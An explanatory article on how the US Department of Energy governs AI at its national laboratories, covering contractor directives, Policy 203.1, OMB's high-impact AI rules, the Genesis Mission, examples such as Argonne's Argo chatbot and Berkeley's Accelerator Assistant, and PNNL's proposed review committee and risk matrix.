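# AI governance at national laboratories: safety review, industry partnerships and deployment

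## What national laboratories are and where AI enters their work

A national laboratory is a research institution that a government owns or funds to carry out long-term public missions, such as running particle accelerators and supercomputers or maintaining nuclear weapons. The United States Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 of them. Their staff now write and code with chatbots, train artificial intelligence (AI) models on scientific data, let AI software run instruments, and test models that outside companies have built. AI governance at the laboratories consists of the rules, review bodies, contracts and technical controls for this work.

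Ten of the 17 laboratories belong to DOE's Office of Science, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. In 2026 those ten had 28,445 staff and a combined operating budget of $9.8 billion, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026). Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The other four belong to the department's energy and clean-up offices.

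The split between science and weapons laboratories affects how they can use AI. Science laboratories publish much of their work and lend their instruments to outside researchers, while weapons laboratories do much of their work on classified networks, where a commercial chatbot needs separate approval. The NNSA Administrator also has a statutory power to set policies for the NNSA alone unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them. The Department of Energy's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024), the order that governs how DOE makes its internal rules, preserves this power.

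### Government property, contractor staff

Every DOE laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory is government-owned and contractor-operated, according to Higinbotham's *DOE Overview*. The contractor, which may be a university, a consortium, a non-profit body or a company, runs the laboratory and employs its staff. For instance, the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists Iowa State University as the contractor for Ames Laboratory and UChicago Argonne LLC as the contractor for Argonne.

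The contractor model dates from the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project used contractors to recruit scientists for the atomic bomb. Congress continued it in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The office says the government now sets research objectives and keeps controls over security, safety and spending, while the contractor runs day-to-day operations. DOE can replace the contractor without dismantling the laboratory.

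A rule for federal staff therefore does not automatically bind the people who work at a laboratory. DOE writes most of its internal rules as directives, which are instructions to the department's own offices. Under *970.0470-1 General*, a section of DOE's procurement regulation, a directive applies to a contractor only through a contract clause. Under that clause, *970.5204-2 Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), federal, state and local laws and regulations bind the contractor whether or not the contract mentions them, but DOE directives do so only if they appear on List B, an appendix to the contract.

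DOE's worker-safety requirements bind contractors more strongly than a contract directive would, because DOE issued them as a regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 851* (2010) covers contractors' activities at DOE sites directly and has its own procedures for investigating violations. If an AI-driven robot injures a technician, that regulation will usually apply, even if the contract contains no directive on AI.

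A directive takes longer to arrive:

1. The DOE office that writes an order puts any duties for contractors in a separate attachment, the Contractor Requirements Document.
2. The contracting officer, the federal official who manages the contract, notifies the contractor in writing that the department intends to add the document to List B.
3. The contractor has 30 days to report what compliance would do to cost, schedule and technical work.
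4. The contracting officer decides, at least 30 days before the change takes effect.

The contractor can object to a change to List B but cannot veto it, because the officer may make the change unilaterally. The weakness is that someone has to start the process, so an order can apply at headquarters for months before it applies at a laboratory. If its drafters attach no Contractor Requirements Document, it may never apply there. Cancelling a directive also does not by itself release a contractor whose contract still lists it. Finding out which rules bind a particular laboratory therefore requires reading its contract. Berkeley Lab's *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses* is a public guide to the computing directives active in one such contract. The same problem applies to AI rules, because DOE's policy on generative AI leaves contractors' use of these tools under the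 rules that already covered them.

### Four uses of AI and what can go wrong

AI safety at a laboratory means preventing four kinds of harm: leaks of protected data, wrong results that people rely on, physical accidents, and the misuse of dangerous knowledge. Any use of AI can cause more than one of these harms, but each of the four uses has a typical danger.

AI assistants for staff can leak sensitive information when someone pastes an unpublished result or a controlled document into a prompt and the text is sent to a company's servers. In January 2024, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, gave its whole staff a chatbot called Argo that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025), in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, studied its first eight months through usage records, a survey of 66 employees and interviews with 22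 of them. Employees worried about data security, false answers, and colleagues trusting the tool too much.

Argonne tried to close that route by using a private instance of the model, sharing no queries with OpenAI, storing no conversations, and requiring a laboratory login. Because it stores no conversations, the laboratory can see who used Argo, when, and how long the queries were, but it cannot check later whether anyone typed in something they should not have. The survey does not show how often data leak either, because its respondents were volunteers from a staff of several thousand and described their concerns rather than actual incidents.

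Models built for research can also produce wrong results that look right. Argonne leads one of the larger efforts to build such models, the Transformational AI Models Consortium. DOE awarded it $30 million in December 2025 to develop "self-improving" models for several fields of science and engineering, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). Training on scientific text does not by itself make a model reliable. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) compared how often general and science-specialised language models hallucinate, or state false things as fact. On physics questions, the rate was 32% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 82% for both Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Sonnet 3.7 and FORGE, a model that Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained on scientific papers. However, another language model did the scoring, and a second scoring method produced a somewhat different ranking.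 Newer models have also replaced the commercial ones in the comparison, so the percentages are weak evidence about any laboratory's current tools.

A clearer picture of the danger comes from a general-purpose coding agent, a program that writes and edits software largely by itself. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a test in which the agent had to turn a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into code. Tritium gets trapped in defects in a material, and when heat repairs the defects the tritium escapes. The agent left out the term for that escape,

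$$-k_{dp-da}\,C_T,$$

so the code overestimated the trapped tritium and failed to respond properly to heating. The agent had not invented the mistake. It copied an omission in the paper it was working from. The code was valid and plausible, automated checks alone did not catch the error, and it took hostile human review and extensive testing to find it. Written coding and testing rules for the agent made hallucinations rarer without eliminating them.

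AI can cause physical accidents once it directs an instrument. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a language-model system called the Accelerator Assistant can carry out experiments on the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies light to more than 40 experimental stations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. An operator types a request in ordinary English. The system restates it as a task, picks the tools it needs, and writes a complete plan before calling any of them. It then finds the relevant control channels, retrieves past readings, and writes a Python script, which normally runs in an isolated software container. An operator must approve any script before it can change a setting on the accelerator.

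In the demonstration, the system moved a set of adjustable magnets through 30 positions and back while measuring the size of the beam. Preparation took a few minutes, where an expert would have needed several hours, but the measurement still took about an hour. A wrong magnet setting can damage hardware, and any loss of the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour.

Operator approval is the main safeguard here, but a facility can configure the same software to require approval only for sensitive operations. The safeguard also depends on an operator who can spot a bad value in a script that nobody in the control room wrote. Hellert and colleagues state that the system upheld the facility's safety constraints, but they do not report how many scripts operators refused or corrected, so it is unclear how often operators catch errors.

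Dangerous knowledge matters most when laboratories test other organisations' models. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the Department of Energy lists models for nuclear nonproliferation that also help it assess the nuclear-related risks of outside companies' proprietary models. A chatbot could help someone build a weapon, and judging whether its answers would help takes people who know how weapons work. Most of what they know is classified. Testers could miss a dangerous capability in a model that a company then releases, or they could leak their questions and graded answers, which would help a weapon builder by showing which answers were correct. Laboratories also run tests unrelated to weapons. For example, a testbed at Livermore checks whether models are secure enough for use in the energy system.

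Much of the vocabulary for such risks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (describe the system, its setting and who could be hurt), measure (test for the risks and track them) and manage (decide how to respond to the risks, and act). For the Accelerator Assistant, mapping would mean listing the settings that can damage hardware, measuring would mean counting how often proposed scripts contain unsafe values, and managing would mean blocking those values. NIST doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so a laboratory can complete all four functions and still accept a risk that an outsider would refuse.

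### The Genesis Mission

DOE is expanding AI across the laboratories through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to build a single platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and agents, and tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing". It gave the Secretary 240 days to review which laboratories could run AI-directed experiments with robots, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform.

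The order's safeguards are mostly about security: classification, supply chains, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of users. The Secretary must also report to the President every year on the platform's status, integration across laboratories, user engagement, research results, partnerships, and any further authority or support the programme needs. The order does not require this report to cover accidents, wrong results or misuse, though DOE may collect such information through other channels.

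The mission's best-known goal, doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, is not in the order. The Department of Energy (DOE) set that goal, which appears in its *A National Mission to Accelerate Science Through Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear how anyone would tell whether productivity had doubled. Zhang reported that when a congressman asked Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, about measuring success, Gil named computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and adoption by scientists. These mostly measure inputs and uptake rather than productivity.

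The programme has grown quickly. For its first anniversary DOE published figures in the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), where the department now calls AI "Super Intelligence":

| Measure | DOE's figure, 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research projects | 297 |
| Participating institutions | 369 |
| National science and technology challenges | 33, up from 26 |
| Federal agencies | 20 |
| AI tools and computing from partners | $2.5 billion |

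These numbers come from the department, and not all of them match outside reporting. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts the number of agencies at around 15. The $2.5 billion is largely computing time and access to models, so its value depends on how the companies price their own products. The executive order committed no public money. When FedScoop reported, Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office.

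DOE promotes the platform as fast to use. A video it showed at a summit in July 2026 promised users of its model gateway "No waiting on procurement", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Skipping procurement does not mean skipping security review, but it removes a delay in which somebody might have asked what a model was for. That makes any remaining review more important.

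### Four levels of evidence

Asking whether a safeguard works involves four questions: whether it exists, whether people follow it, whether it changes what projects do, and whether it prevents harm. Each is harder to answer than the one before, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

The AI Governance Board is the Department of Energy's senior committee on AI. The department's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that the board exists, with the Deputy Secretary as chair and the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Checking whether people follow this arrangement would require records of the board's meetings and a list of the matters that should have reached it, to compare with those that did. Checking whether the board changes projects would require comparing plans before and after it discussed them. Even then, it would be hard to interpret a board that never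 changed anything, since it may approve plans without real scrutiny, or teams may have fixed their plans beforehand because the board exists.

Preventing harm is the hardest effect of review to show, because serious accidents are rare. A laboratory could go ten years without one because its review board is excellent, or because it was lucky despite a useless board. Better evidence would come from near misses that reviewers caught, from deliberately flawed proposals submitted as a test, or from comparing similar laboratories with and without the review. The tritium code is a small example of a helpful record. Reviewers found a specific error and the team could say how it would have affected the results, which is good evidence that review changed the project. It is still unknown whether the uncorrected code would have harmed anyone.

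## Who has authority over AI: the Department of Energy's rules

Authority over DOE's use of AI starts with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), directs agency heads to appoint a Chief AI Officer and apply minimum safeguards to their riskiest uses of AI. Large departments must also set up a governance board. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-review article, classes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures.

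Authority over AI at the Department of Energy passes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to the department's AI Governance Board, then to its Chief AI Officer, and finally to a security official at each laboratory. OMB wanted decisions made quickly. When the White House (2025) released OMB memorandum M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The memorandum requires agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI use, so most decisions never reach the top of the department.

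### The board, the Chief AI Officer and the security official

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes an AI Governance Board led by the Deputy Secretary and the Chief AI Officer. The other members represent offices such as IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights, and all members must be federal employees. The board must meet at least once a year. It develops DOE's AI governance, advises on strategy and budgets, and settles policy conflicts that its sub-groups refer to it. A secretariat records the board's decisions in a "Summary of Conclusions", but neither the plan nor M-25-21 requires DOE to publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check what the board has decided.

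The plan treats the national laboratories as non-governmental bodies, because contractors run nearly all of them. Laboratory staff may give the board information and individual advice when the chair and vice-chair invite them, but they may not take part in its decisions. The board must also avoid inviting the same outsiders regularly because, according to DOE, they could appear to be permanent members or to receive preferential treatment.

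This rule makes it harder for a contractor to shape rules in its own favour. But it also means that the people who run the supercomputers and particle accelerators have no vote on the rules for them, and that the board cannot count on having the same laboratory experts at each meeting. The laboratories have other channels, including a working group they share with headquarters.

The Chief AI Officer decides on high-impact uses. OMB allows an agency to give this title to an official who already holds another post, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The plan does not give the board the job of reviewing individual projects, and the board may meet only once a year, which is too seldom for that work.

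Most AI tools need a security decision but not the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under Policy 203.1, the Department of Energy's policy on generative AI, the chief information security officer or authorizing official of each laboratory, site or DOE office makes that decision. For a commercial cloud service, the official grants an authority to operate and checks that the service complies with FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud products. For an open-source model or one that a laboratory built, the official must instead approve an equally rigorous security assessment.

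An authority to operate shows that an official has accepted the security risk. It is poor evidence that a chatbot's answers are correct, because a secure system can still produce false statements. Security review can also be slow. The Department of Energy reported in October 2025 that many advanced AI services were waiting for FedRAMP authorization, and that its own cloud procedures caused more delay after authorization.

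### What Policy 203.1 requires of users

M-25-21 set a 270-day deadline for a generative AI policy. DOE approved Policy 203.1 on the last day, 29 December 2025, and amended it on 28 January 2026.

The policy makes users responsible for the accuracy, completeness and appropriateness of any AI output they rely on. They must check the facts and context, look for possible hallucinations, and check more carefully when more depends on the output. Any direct output with a legal or binding effect must be labeled as AI-generated.

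This is a demanding standard for an individual. An ordinary user with a deadline could easily miss an error like the one in the tritium code, and would still be responsible for it. The policy also does not require users to record their checks, so DOE has no simple way to know whether they did them.

Users may enter only the kinds of data that a tool is approved to handle. If a chatbot is approved only for open data, nobody may enter proprietary information, personal details or controlled unclassified information, which the government protects but does not classify. The limit also applies to prompts in combination, since several harmless questions can together reveal something sensitive. Anyone unsure whether information is classified must ask a classification specialist before using the tool.

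Prompts and outputs may also count as federal records, which the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act. DOE gave itself six months, until the end of June 2026, to set requirements for mandatory training on all of this.

### How a high-impact use gets approval

M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

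- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

A use can still belong to this category when a human makes the final decision. The Office of Management and Budget also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several occur at laboratories, including control of access to government facilities, work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents, and robots that could seriously injure people.

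For generative AI, the steps at DOE are as follows:

1. The system owner decides whether the use is likely to be high-impact. DOE's High-Impact AI Working Group has written a checklist for this.
2. The owner's team tests the system and writes an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights.
3. A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment.
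4. An official reads those comments and signs to accept the risk.
5. The Chief AI Officer approves the use before deployment. A tool that already has approval needs it again for any new high-impact use.
6. After deployment, the agency monitors the system, trains its operators, provides human oversight, collects feedback, and offers people a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

If the owner wrongly decides at the first step that a use is not high-impact, the later steps may never happen. Owners have a reason to decide that way, because a high-impact use requires tests, paperwork and a wait for approval.

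DOE can catch such mistakes when its chief information officer's staff review IT purchases. Under the compliance plan, they will request the checklist for AI purchases. DOE could also catch mistakes through its yearly AI use case inventory. But a model that staff download for free or build themselves may involve no purchase, and it could run for months before the next inventory. In October 2025, DOE was still planning a process for uses that appear between inventories. The check is stronger for the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact, because an official who decides that such a use is not high-impact must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, who can overrule the decision.

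The Chief AI Officer can waive a federal safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB does not allow the officer to delegate this power. The officer must renew each waiver yearly and report it to OMB within 30 days, and DOE must publish a summary. DOE's policy also requires an audit of exceptions, but it assigns the audit to the Chief AI Officer, who granted them. The report to OMB is therefore the more independent check, although it comes after the decision.

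Pilot projects can get through review faster. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The team must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. DOE's expedited review is stricter, excluding pilots that involve sensitive data or critical operations. Neither sets a maximum length, so a pilot could continue for a long time without full review.

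The high-impact requirements took effect on 2 April 2026, and owners had to bring existing uses into compliance by then or stop them. Owners must also report unanticipated incidents to the Chief AI Officer, but only those "with a legal or binding significant effect". A wrongly rejected job application would probably qualify. Damage to an instrument might not, although other DOE rules may require reporting it.

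### What binds laboratory staff

Policy 203.1 applies to DOE's offices and "their staff at DOE sites", including the laboratories. These staff are mainly federal employees, but few people at a typical laboratory are federally employed. DOE leaves contractors' use of generative AI under existing rules, including federal information-security law, OMB directives, executive orders and DOE orders. The policy also has no Contractor Requirements Document, the attachment that normally makes a directive part of a laboratory's contract. Its new duties, such as labelling and getting the Chief AI Officer's approval, therefore do not automatically bind contractor staff.

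The policy is not entirely consistent about how it applies to contractors. It requires both contractors and federal employees to follow data markings and security controls, and it commits DOE to training "all personnel". The data requirements mostly repeat duties that contractors already have under other orders. It is less clear whether DOE can require contractor staff to take the training without changing their contracts.

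M-25-21 covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, which could include much of a laboratory's work. But it is an instruction to agency heads, and it makes DOE responsible, not the laboratory's employees. DOE would normally have to pass the duty on through a contract.

Of the directives that bind laboratory staff through the contract, the cybersecurity order is usually the most important for AI. Policy 203.1 cites the current version, Order 205.1D, which replaced Order 205.1C (Department of Energy, 2024). Berkeley Lab's public guide still lists 205.1C as the version active in its contract. The guide is not the official record and may be out of date, but if it is correct, the laboratory's contract contains an older cybersecurity order than the one DOE's AI policy relies on.

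Such gaps can be accidental. The Department of Energy's *DOE M 205.1-5* (2008), a procurement notice about an earlier cybersecurity manual, warned that some heads of DOE field offices might not know about the manual's new contractor requirements, even though they had to decide which contracts would include them. The notice therefore advised contracting officers to prompt the office heads. DOE still adds directives to contracts one at a time.

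Even a requirement in the contract may not apply to a laboratory. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Summary of Order* goes through an order on identity credentials line by line. One line requires upgrades to "existing DOE information systems". The laboratory marked it as not a requirement, saying it does not manage any. A future AI rule for "DOE systems" could fail to apply for the same reason.

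DOE's advice reaches contractors more easily than its rules do. In June 2024 it distributed a 61-page Generative AI Reference Guide to employees and contractors, FedScoop reported. More than 30 DOE offices, sites and laboratories helped write its second version, according to the Department of Energy. The guide covers good practice, such as keeping a human involved, but it is not formal policy, so a laboratory that wants its staff to follow the guide has to write its own rule.

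Both M-25-21 and Policy 203.1 also exclude AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. This exclusion covers much of the most sensitive work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Rules on classification and weapons safety still apply there, but the requirements for the Chief AI Officer's approval and public summaries of waivers do not. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold summaries from the public, but a weaker one for omitting a similar approval inside the government. Classified rules may already require such an approval.

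### The research exclusion

The widest gap is in research, because Policy 203.1 does not apply when people use generative AI "to carry out basic research or applied research". The Office of Management and Budget defines basic research as work to gain knowledge without a specific application in mind, and applied research as work to gain knowledge for a specific practical aim. These two categories cover most of what a science laboratory does.

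DOE's reason is that it does not want to restrict "the rapid iteration cycles essential for scientific progress". This concern is reasonable, because a scientist may try several models in a week and change the prompts every day, and requiring Washington's approval for each version would stop the work. Many early errors affect only the team, and colleagues can find others before publication. Security and worker-safety rules still apply.

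The main objection to the exclusion is that it depends on the purpose of the work rather than its danger. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it directs robots that could seriously injure someone or decides how to handle hazardous chemicals. But if a laboratory does this as research, the exclusion applies first and the presumption has no effect. For example, when the Accelerator Assistant at Berkeley carries out an experiment, it probably counts as research and needs no approval from the Chief AI Officer, although a wrong magnet setting can damage the accelerator. If operators used the same software for routine adjustments, it might no longer count as research, yet the risk would be the same.

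DOE has also left the boundary of the research exclusion vague. The policy does not assign anyone to decide whether a project is research, or when a research tool has become part of normal operations. DOE mentions "experimental development" as well as research when explaining its reasons for the exclusion, but the exclusion itself covers only basic and applied research. A team building a prototype could reasonably conclude either that its work is excluded or that it is not.

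The argument about rapid iteration is strongest for a model that a few scientists are trying out on a computer, and much weaker for a tool that people use every day or that controls equipment, because such a tool should not change every few hours. DOE could end the exclusion when a model is put to either of these uses and still leave exploratory work alone.

The Department of Energy (DOE) widened the policy's exemption for research in January 2026. The December 2025 version did not exempt research to develop particular generative AI applications for the department's or the nation's use, "such as the Genesis Mission". The January amendment deleted this exception. DOE labelled the amendment an administrative change and gave no reason in the policy for the deletion. The exception never required any Genesis project to seek the Chief AI Officer's approval, because the high-impact requirements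 did not start until April.

DOE cannot remove OMB's requirements by changing its own policy. OMB's memo M-25-21 still covers research to develop particular AI applications for an agency's own use. A high-impact Genesis tool for DOE itself would therefore need the federal safeguards, including independent review, even if DOE's policy no longer requires the Chief AI Officer to approve it. A research tool for outside scientists or companies could fall outside both the memo and DOE's policy.

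### Three tools under the rules

Suppose a laboratory wants to give its staff a chatbot for writing and coding. The laboratory's security official must approve it and decide what data they may enter. The Chief AI Officer has no role, because nobody is using the answers as a principal basis for serious decisions. But if federal staff in a safety office started using the chatbot to decide how workers should handle a toxic chemical, that would be a new high-impact use and would need the Chief AI Officer's approval. The system owner might not notice the change, especially if the service stores no conversations, as with Argonne's Argo.

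If DOE headquarters uses a tool to rank applicants for federal jobs, OMB presumes that the tool is high-impact. The owner must test it and assess its impact, an independent reviewer must comment, and an official must accept the risk. If the tool uses generative AI, the Chief AI Officer must then approve it. If it uses an older kind of machine learning, Policy 203.1 does not apply, but the safeguards in M-25-21 still do. In that case, under the compliance plan, the Chief AI Officer becomes involved only if the owner cannot apply those safeguards, and then decides between a waiver and ending the tool's use.

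The outcome could be quite different if the contractor at Argonne used the same tool. OMB's presumption covers only "Federal employment", and the contractor's staff are not federal employees. The general definition of high-impact AI includes access to employment, but it is unclear whether a contractor hiring its own staff is using AI on DOE's behalf. Policy 203.1 leaves the contractor under existing rules. The laboratory's security official would have to approve the system and employment-discrimination law would apply, but the contractor could probably use the tool without the Chief AI Officer's approval. An applicant could therefore have less protection at a laboratory than at headquarters.

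The last case is a model that suggests new materials for batteries. This is research, so the Chief AI Officer does not have to approve it, but the security official still has to authorize the computing system. If a robot then makes the materials from hazardous chemicals, that work needs approval under the laboratory's own controls on experiments, which a later section describes. If DOE starts using the model for a decision of its own, such as choosing materials for a safety-critical part of one of its facilities, that use would no longer be research and would probably be high-impact, so the Chief AI Officer would have to approve it.

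### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The earlier memorandum had separate categories for "rights-impacting" AI, which affects things such as civil liberties and access to services, and "safety-impacting" AI, which affects things such as human life, the environment and infrastructure. Agencies had to apply its safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. OMB withdrew the memorandum four months after that deadline and gave agencies another year to meet the new requirements.

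| Subject | 2024 memorandum | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Board meetings | At least two a year | No minimum (DOE requires one) |
| Environmental damage | In the definition | Not in the definition |
| Workplace robots | Presumed safety-impacting | Presumed high-impact only if they could cause significant injury |
| Hiring tools | Presumed rights-impacting for any employment | Presumed high-impact for federal employment only |
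| Deciding that a presumed use is exempt | Chief AI Officer decides and reports to OMB within 30 days | An agency official decides and notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| People affected by a decision | Notice, human review, and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal where appropriate |

Many of the safeguards survived, including tests before deployment, impact assessments, independent review and public summaries of waivers. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses this in its title, while the Federation of American Scientists describes the 2025 approach as more flexible and more dependent on each agency. Both descriptions are fair, because the procedure is similar but officials close to a project have more freedom to decide that the procedure does not apply.

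The 2024 memorandum was also stricter about when to stop using AI. Agencies were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 requires an official to sign an acceptance of the risk, and agencies must stop using the AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but it does not include the same comparison of benefits and risks.

The two memoranda treat research in almost the same way. Both exclude basic and applied research, except work to develop particular applications for an agency. DOE's policy followed this model for 30 days, until the January amendment.

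## Review boards for AI projects

DOE's generative AI policy excludes research, so a laboratory will usually have to conduct any review of the AI in a research project itself before the project starts. Laboratories already have a model for this in the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects. *An Ethics-Based Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Baweja, Washton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar committee for generative AI, adapted from the IRB, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which Battelle runs for DOE in Washington State.

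### How an IRB works

The term institutional review board (IRB) entered US regulation in 1974. Five years later a national commission published the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Common Rule of 1991 made them part of federal regulation. It covers all human-subject research that a federal department conducts or supports, including at national laboratories.

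An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not review their own projects. Researchers send the board a protocol, a written plan that explains what will happen to participants and how the team will choose them and obtain their consent. The board checks that the plan minimises the risks, that the benefits justify the remaining risks, and that the team will protect participants' safety and privacy. It can approve the study, require changes or refuse it.

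The amount of review depends on the risk:

- **Exempt** studies need no IRB review. Examples are comparisons of ordinary teaching methods and some analyses of anonymised data.
- **Expedited** studies go to a single member. They must pose no more than minimal risk and fit a listed category, such as collecting biological samples by non-invasive means.
- **Full** review brings in the whole board, for everything riskier.

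Institutional review boards (IRBs) protect the people who take part in a study, and most AI research has no participants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that federal guidance also tells boards not to weigh "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A team that trains a model on chemical structures would therefore normally not need IRB approval, regardless of what others could later do with the model.

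It is hard to show that IRBs protect people because covered research cannot start without going through the system, which leaves no natural group of similar, unreviewed studies for comparison. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the complex regulations behind IRBs can produce "ethical window dressing" instead of ethical behaviour.

Even experienced reviewers may need help to judge how risky an AI study is. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* presents a reference tool meant to keep reviewers from treating low-risk AI studies as high-risk, or the reverse. Several institutions have tried the tool and sent its developers feedback, which shows some demand for such help but not that the tool has prevented harm to participants. Baweja and colleagues chose the institutional review board (IRB) because it offers a ready-made structure, but they present no data on how well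 the IRB works.

### PNNL's proposed committee

Baweja and colleagues call their version the GenAI assurance committee. A full review needs at least six reviewers, drawn from a larger pool, who between them fill six roles:

- The **chair** runs the meetings, keeps the records and tells teams what the committee has decided.
- The **data scientist** judges whether the technical methods reduce the project's ethical risks.
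- The **AI ethicist** has a certificate in AI ethics or other credible expertise.
- The **non-technical member** represents the wider community.
- The **domain expert** knows the field in which the team will use the AI, such as nuclear security or chemistry, and looks for dangers that an outsider would miss.
- The **unaffiliated member** does not work for PNNL and watches for institutional bias, such as a wish to please a research sponsor.

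One person can fill more than one role, so the outside member may also be the non-technical one. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The project manager answers two screening questions in the laboratory's project-risk system: does the project significantly involve AI or machine learning, and does it significantly involve generative AI?
2. The director of the project management office consults the committee, rates the project with a risk matrix, and decides whether it is exempt or needs expedited or full review.
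3. For a project that is not exempt, the manager fills in an application. The expedited form has 19 questions and the full form has 25, on matters such as data, accuracy, human control, security and privacy.
4. One member reviews an expedited application, and at least six review a full one. They approve it, request changes or reject it.
5. During the project, the manager reports incidents, such as harm to users, a loss of privacy or invalid results. The manager also reports changes that affect the risk. The committee may ask the team to stop work until it has changed its methods.
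6. The original reviewers look at the project again every year.
7. At close-out, the manager summarises the results. If the system is going into operation, the manager also explains how someone will monitor it.

If the committee rejects an application, the team may not go ahead without making substantial changes and applying again, but Baweja and colleagues consider rejections unlikely.

The later steps are weaker. The yearly review is mainly a progress update from the manager, and no one inspects the system or its logs. After close-out the committee has no role, even if the system has just gone into daily use. That may be when it first affects people outside the team and staff start finding new uses for it.

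### The risk matrix

The matrix has six rows, one for each kind of risk:

| Domain | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Team knows the field, can easily spot and correct failures, and has ways to check accuracy | Team has gaps in its knowledge, or accuracy is hard to assess | Team has limited understanding of the field, or no way to assess accuracy |
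| Fairness | Output has no substantial effect on people; team can find and reduce any bias | Output may have a substantial effect; some bias may be hard to address | Output will have a substantial effect; bias is hard to detect or reduce |
| Safety | Very little added potential for harm; team can contain failures | Possible safety problems that are easy to identify and manage; a failure would not cause significant harm | High risk of harm from failures, which would be hard to control |
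| Accountability and transparency | Team reviews all output and knows the system's limits; no outside publication, or one with a documented workflow and mainly human ideas | Outside publication in which AI has a larger role, with a documented workflow | Formal outside publication in which AI has a significant role in the ideas, writing and conclusions; possibly no record of the workflow |
| Privacy | Open, non-sensitive data, or a system approved for the sensitive data it will receive | Open data, but the work may produce sensitive information, such as intellectual property | Data may include personal, classified, business-sensitive or other restricted information |
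| Security | Protections are in place and the system resists foreseeable attacks | Protections are in place, but attacks are harder to foresee | Protections are unclear or missing, and attacks are more likely to succeed |

A project is exempt if every row is low. If any row is medium and none is high, it gets expedited review, and a single high row means full review. If low, medium and high count as 0, 1 and 2, and $r_1$ to $r_6$ are the scores for the six rows, the tier depends only on the largest score:

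$$R = \max(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_6)$$

Using the maximum instead of an average prevents a team from offsetting a serious safety risk by handling its data well. But it also means that a project with six medium risks gets the same single reviewer as a project with one medium risk.

Many risk matrices combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity, but this one has no scale for either. Its ratings depend on words such as "substantial" and "significant", so two careful people could rate the same project differently. The matrix also does not cover all seven NIST principles the committee is supposed to apply. Baweja and colleagues left out explainability because nobody can yet reliably explain why a generative model produced a particular output.

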